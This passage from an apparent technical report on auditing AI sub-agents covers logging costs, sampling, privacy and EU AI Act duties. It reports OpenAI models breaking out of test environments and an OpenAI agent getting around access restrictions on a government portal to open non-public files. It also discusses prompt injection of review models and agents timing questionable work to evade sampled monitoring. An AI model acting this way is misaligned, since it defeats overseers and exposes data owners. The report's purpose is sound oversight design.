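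Greenblatt also explains what the investigation could not settle. OpenAI had described unsanctioned message boards in use since May and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope, as was the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe, but METR and Redwood did not check its claims.

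Having records did not guarantee that anyone acted on them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and would ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

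The other incident shows how long an affected organisation can go without finding out. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching government spending on medicines, got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files. The agency responsible, Services Australia, was notified on 10 September, 84 days later. The article contrasts this with an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and staff contained the problem within an hour.

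These dates alone do not explain the delay. OpenAI might have taken weeks to notice the access, to understand it or to decide whom to tell, and each would call for a different remedy. An incident record should therefore show separately when the action occurred, when the first alert was raised, when a person confirmed it and when the notification was sent. Log retention also matters, because if the portal had kept its access logs for only 60 days, they would have been deleted before the agency knew to look for them.

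### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

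These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety rules.

The Act leaves most of the log format unspecified. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. It also does not mention delegation IDs, and it lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. A company could therefore keep automatic logs for six months and still not know which grant a sub-agent had opened a file under.

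The sales agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. An agent that used the same pay table and sales figures to recommend promotions or dismissals probably would, because the high-risk uses include employment decisions.

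## What measurement costs and how to choose how much

Measuring what a sub-agent does may slow its tool calls, and the records take up storage. Someone also has to write and run searches, people have to read the results, and the records may expose private data. Researchers have mostly measured delay and storage, because a program can time a call or count bytes automatically. The labor and the privacy risk will often matter more.

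### Measured delays and record sizes

*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a design in which staff can freely edit an agent's instructions and tone while a separate, audited component carries out its actions. Xi timed the audit records in a test program that kept them in memory and in a pilot product for financial institutions that wrote them to a database. The table compares these times with figures for four other systems. Nian and colleagues report the figures for Aegis, which examines tool calls before they run.

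| System | What the delay covers | Delay per call or record | Record size | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Sharad's gateway | Adding the delegation ID and related fields | 0.01 ms median; 0.29 ms at the 95th percentile | 588 bytes, up from 341 | About 70,000 events in a small local deployment |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder | Recording one event with all protections | 0.048 ms median; 30 ms at the 99th percentile | 512 bytes, against 272 for a plain log | 10,000 synthetic events, repeated 30 times on one computer |
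| Shah and Kathrotia's recorder | Writing a record and running fixed checks | Medians from 0.013 to 0.082 ms, by type of record | 421 to 711 bytes | 20,000 operations |
| Aegis | Scanning a call, applying the policy and a network round trip | 8.3 ms median; 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile | Not given | 1,000 consecutive calls |
| Xi's test program | One audit write to memory | Medians from 0.04 to 0.06 ms | Not given | Five models, five rounds each |
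| Xi's pilot product | One audit write to a database | Medians of 6.34 and 8.87 ms in two modes | Not given | 20 and 11 writes |

Even the slowest median write time would hardly lengthen the sales run. Twenty-six database writes at 8.87 milliseconds each take 0.23 seconds, and the run lasts 11 minutes. In the pilot product, the permission checks, content scans and audit writes together took at most 0.11 per cent of the running time. That figure excludes the wait for approvals, which was 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per round. A manager who read a message carefully before approving it would take longer.

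The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the delays cover different work. Mishra and Sharad report only the time their extra fields add. The Flight Recorder's 0.048 milliseconds is the total time to record an event. A plain log took 0.020 milliseconds in the same test, so the protections added about 0.027 milliseconds, although the paper describes the full 0.048 as added delay. Aegis's figure includes a trip to another program and back, which the in-memory recorders avoid.

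Medians also don't reflect occasional slow calls. After every 100 events, the Flight Recorder closes a batch and signs a transaction, and signing takes about 30 milliseconds. If the agent had to wait for each signature, the average delay per event would be roughly 0.35 milliseconds, about seven times the median. In a real deployment, Bindschaedler and colleagues would submit the transaction in the background.

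The time it takes to write a record also depends heavily on where the software stores it. Xi's database writes took over 100 times as long as the writes to memory, though the two programs differed in other ways. However, a crash would destroy any records held only in memory. Shah and Kathrotia's size figures exclude full transcripts, which their design stores elsewhere. Mishra and Sharad expect their overhead to rise at production scale.

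Publishing evidence outside the organisation is a separate cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost public blockchain built on Ethereum. They measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by an assumed fee. At their assumed fee for Ethereum itself, the cost would be $6,885. A million sales delegations a day would produce 26 million events, which would cost about $600 a day to anchor on the low-cost network or $1.8 million a day on Ethereum.

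Larger batches are cheaper but leave recent events unprotected for longer. At one event per second, batches of 10 would cost $22.95 per 100,000 events on the low-cost network, and a new value would appear every 10 seconds. Batches of 1,000 would cost $0.23, but an intruder could have almost 17 minutes to rewrite events before the next value appeared.

### When small delays add up

Delay matters more when a sub-agent makes many quick calls. Suppose a sub-agent checks whether 10,000 files exist, one at a time. At 8.3 milliseconds per call, Aegis would add 83 seconds. The Flight Recorder would add about 3.5 seconds at the average estimated above.

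A recorder that is quick on every call can also stop all the agents that depend on it. Earlier versions of AGA's gateway did this when they exported receipts. They rebuilt the log's whole Merkle tree for each receipt, so doubling the number of receipts roughly quadrupled the work. Exporting 4,000 receipts took 43.8 seconds. By the same scaling, 1,000 would have taken about 2.7 seconds and 2,500 about 17 seconds.

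According to the documentation that Glama reproduces, version 3.6.6 builds the tree once and takes every proof from it. For 4,000 receipts, this reduces the number of hash calculations from about 16 million to about 4,000. The exported file still grows with the number of receipts, and the gateway does nothing else during an export, so a large enough export could still delay calls. An operator could wait for a quiet period to export, but until then the receipts exist only in the gateway's memory.

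### Scanning and model review

A deterministic record takes little compute because the software already has the information. It copies the tool's name and the time, computes a hash and adds an entry to the log. Deterministic checks, such as comparing two hashes or testing whether a child's permissions are a subset of its parent's, are also simple. A content scanner has to search the text of each call, so its work grows with the length of the payload. A model-based check takes even more compute because a language model has to process that text.

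A simple content scan may take less time than writing a durable audit record. In Xi's measurements of the pilot product, a scan for confidential data took about 3.7 milliseconds, less than writing the audit record to the database. This suggests that Shah and Kathrotia generalize too broadly about scanning when they conclude that content scanning and model-based checks account for most of the delay in recording. Their evidence on scanning is Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds, which also covers the network trip and the policy check.

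Model review takes a lot of time and tokens. According to Nian and colleagues, a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. If a model reviewed each of the 26 sales calls before it ran, the reviews would take between 26 seconds and 13 minutes, and at the upper end would more than double the length of the run. If each call has 20 kilobytes of content, or about 5,000 tokens at four characters per token, reviewing all 26 would take about 130,000 tokens, almost as many as the sub-agent used to do the work. Reviewing the calls after the run would avoid the delay but use just as many tokens.

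Most of the benefit may come from deterministic checks, which cost less than model-based ones. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with 120 faulty runs, deterministic checks on the runs' full records detected 110, and adding model-based checks raised this to 118. Neither version flagged any of the 120 harmless runs. In the ten faulty runs that the deterministic checks missed, a summary's paraphrasing had lost one of the user's instructions but no name or ID that software could match. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the checks, so the proportions could be very different elsewhere. Still, it makes sense to run deterministic checks on everything and use a model where the exact wording matters, such as when one agent summarises its instructions for another.

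A model that reviews calls can also be attacked. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a sales file to try to make the model approve a call it should flag. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using the model only to extract facts, such as the recipient of a message, and leaving the decision to a fixed rule.

### Storage

At 588 bytes per record, the 26 sales calls produce 15,288 bytes of metadata, or about 15 kilobytes. The table scales this to a million such delegations a day and compares it with storing payloads, which are assumed to be 20 kilobytes per call.

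| What the operator keeps | One delegation | A million a day | Six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 15 kB | 15 GB | 2.8 TB |
| Payloads | 520 kB | 520 GB | 95 TB |

Mishra and Sharad's extra fields account for 6.4 of the 15 gigabytes a day. Leaving them out would save little space overall, because payloads take up 34 times as much space as metadata, and the operator would lose the ability to connect calls to delegations. An operator who wants to save a lot of storage has to start with the payloads.

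The 20-kilobyte figure is an assumption. Text payloads could easily be a tenth of that size. Sub-agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen produce far more data. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps take up about half a megabyte as text records, but hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes with full screenshots. They suggest keeping only the relevant part of each image or the changes from one image to the next.

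Operators can also store the same content only once. If 1,000 sub-agents read the same version of a sales file, the log can hold 1,000 records with the same hash while the payload store holds one copy. This works less well if each copy has its own encryption key, because identical files look different once encrypted.

### Searching and reading the records

Mishra and Sharad's format makes searches simpler to write, but someone has to update its translation rules whenever a tool adds or renames an operation.

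Detailed records of what influenced each action are harder to search. Surapani and colleagues point out that a workflow with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents creates a large network of links, which may take too long to search if an agent has to wait for the result. One solution they mention is selective recording, which keeps full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

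Reviewers' time can cost more than all the computing. Out of 1,000 runs a day, Aegis would flag about 270 harmless ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 22.5 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. A million runs a day would need about 3,000 reviewers.

Recording the right fields in the logs can reduce this work. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay study in which most logs lacked approvals and all lacked timestamps. At that study's false-alarm rate, 1,000 harmless runs a day would take over 24 hours to review. An approval and a timestamp add perhaps a hundred bytes to a record, which is little compared with the review time they can save.

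### Sampling

An operator can save storage and reading time by recording a random share of events. If the software records each event with probability s, the chance of missing one event is 1 − s. The chance of missing all of k independent events is (1 − s)^k, so the chance of recording at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Events of interest | Chance of recording at least one at s = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
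| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

Sampling works well for finding frequent patterns. If a sub-agent repeats the same search 200 times in a loop, a 5 per cent sample will almost certainly include some of the repeats. Sampling also works well for estimating rates. Suppose 1,000 sales runs make 26,000 calls, and 2 per cent of them are retries. A 5 per cent sample would contain 1,300 calls, and the estimated rate would usually fall between 1.2 and 2.8 per cent, which is accurate enough to notice if retries tripled.

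Sampling is a poor way to detect single serious actions. A 5 per cent sample would miss the company-wide post 95 per cent of the time. To connect that post to the pay table, an auditor needs both records, and the chance of having both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia cite a similar finding from a study of shared agent memory, where software could block the leaks the study measured only if it recorded 75 to 90 per cent of the links showing where data came from.

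Recording all the events in 5 per cent of delegations would keep related events together, so the chance of having both the read and the post would be 5 per cent. But because the software would record or miss a delegation's events together, if one sub-agent made 20 suspicious reads under a single delegation, the chance of recording any of them would also be 5 per cent. It would be 64 per cent if the software sampled each read separately. In a chain of delegations, the software should decide whether to record the whole chain when the user makes the original grant, so that the log doesn't include a parent and omit its sub-agents.

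The sample also has to be unpredictable, because an agent that could tell which delegations were in it could save its questionable work for the others. If the software selected delegations using an ordinary hash of their IDs, whoever created the IDs could try several and keep one that fell outside the sample.

One compromise is to keep metadata for every call and payloads for 5 per cent of them. For a million sales delegations a day, this takes 41 gigabytes instead of 535. An auditor would still see every company-wide post in the metadata but would have the content of only one in 20. Because posts are rare and their content matters, it is better to keep the payloads of all posts and sample those of reads.

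Another option is to hold all payloads briefly and decide later which to keep. If the software started keeping payloads only when the sub-agent opened the pay table, it would have no copy of the sales file from 16 calls earlier that mentioned the table. With a one-day buffer, it could keep all the run's payloads based on how the run ended. This reduces long-term storage, but the buffer still holds everything the agents handled that day.

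### Private data in the log

The records that best explain a misuse of private data often contain the same data. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can hold the full task, intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. A thief who could read the log might get private financial data without having access to the finance folder.

Privacy law adds further duties. Surapani and colleagues note that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, organisations must document a lawful basis for using personal data and let people access data about themselves. Meeting these duties is harder when a workflow passes through several companies that have no shared way to combine their records. If a log held the pay of 14 salespeople, the company would have to account for that copy as well as the original.

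The simplest protection is to collect less, such as a row count instead of the salaries. Similarly, in Xi's design the audited component keeps the underlying documents and normally sends back only status summaries, though it can also send content that has passed through a filter for confidential data. But an auditor can't recover data that nobody kept, so if the company later changed the pay table, the row count would not show whether the £84,000 in the post had come from it.

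Encryption allows an operator to keep the content but limit who sees it. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch t from a master secret, and then a key for each event i in the batch:

- Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, t)
- kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, i)

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. Someone with the new key cannot use it to recover the secret. An auditor could therefore use the unencrypted metadata to identify the two questionable sales calls and receive only the keys for those calls.

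The same design makes it difficult to erase one event. If the operator deletes the key for the pay-table read but keeps the batch key, the function can produce the same event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, which affects up to 99 other events. By the same reasoning, the operator would also have to deal with the master secret, since it can regenerate the batch key.

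A separate random key for each event would avoid this problem. At 32 bytes per key, a million sales delegations would need about 0.8 gigabytes of keys a day, which is small compared with the payloads. The operator could then delete one key and its backups without affecting the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether erasing keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

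Retention limits reduce how much a thief could take at once. If the operator deleted payloads after 30 days, the store would hold 15.6 terabytes instead of the 95 that accumulate in six months. But an organisation that learned of an incident after 84 days, as Services Australia did, would have only the incident's metadata left. Operators can suspend deletion for any run that someone has flagged, but that doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed.

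Agents with long-term memory need an exception. Suppose a sub-agent saves the commission total to its memory in January and another agent posts it in September. If the January records are gone, an auditor cannot trace the figure to the pay table. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the parts of a transcript that feed into long-term memory for as long as that memory exists. A short retention limit on logs therefore works only if agents' memories also expire.

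### Matching the detail to the permission

How much to record depends mainly on how much harm a single use of the permission could do. If one use could do serious harm, the log should include every use rather than a sample. If only repeated use is a problem, counts and samples may be enough. Keeping a copy of the payload takes storage space and creates privacy risks, so it is worthwhile mainly when the content determines whether any harm occurred, as it does for messages.

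Keeping payloads selectively saves a lot of storage. In the sales delegation, only the post needs a full copy. With a million such delegations a day, copying only the posts would add 20 gigabytes a day at the assumed size, compared with 520 for copying all payloads.

A permission's risk also depends on what else the sub-agent can do. A public web page could contain a hidden instruction to share secrets, so a sub-agent that can read public pages and also send messages needs fuller records of its reading than one that can only read. When a single permission covers both ordinary and sensitive files, as access to the finance folder does, the stricter requirements should apply unless the gateway can tell the files apart.

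The table below is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Every row assumes that each record includes a delegation ID and that the operator counts all calls.

| Permission | Measurement types | Level of detail | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public data | Event records, sampled if the sub-agent can only read; bytes received | Source, time and content hash; no payload | Reads are frequent and a single one rarely does harm. If the sub-agent can also act, record every source, because one could contain a hidden instruction |
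| Read sensitive data | An event record for every attempt; number of records returned | File, columns, row count and a keyed hash of the result; encrypted payload only for a stated need, with a short retention limit | A single read can matter, but a full copy exposes the same data again |
| Share externally | An event record before and after every attempt; number of recipients; bytes sent | Recipient, approval and an encrypted copy of the message and attachments | Nobody can reliably recall a message, and its content determines the harm |
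| Spend money | An event record before and after every attempt; the payment service's confirmation; total spending across all descendants | Amount, payee, purpose and approval; no card numbers or passwords | One payment can do all the harm, a retry can pay twice, and several sub-agents can overspend together |
| Create sub-agents | A record of every delegation; number of sub-agents and depth of the chain; a state measurement of each sub-agent | Parent ID, permissions, limits, required measurements and the full instructions, encrypted if sensitive | A missing link can hide a whole branch of activity, and delegations are usually rare enough to record in full |
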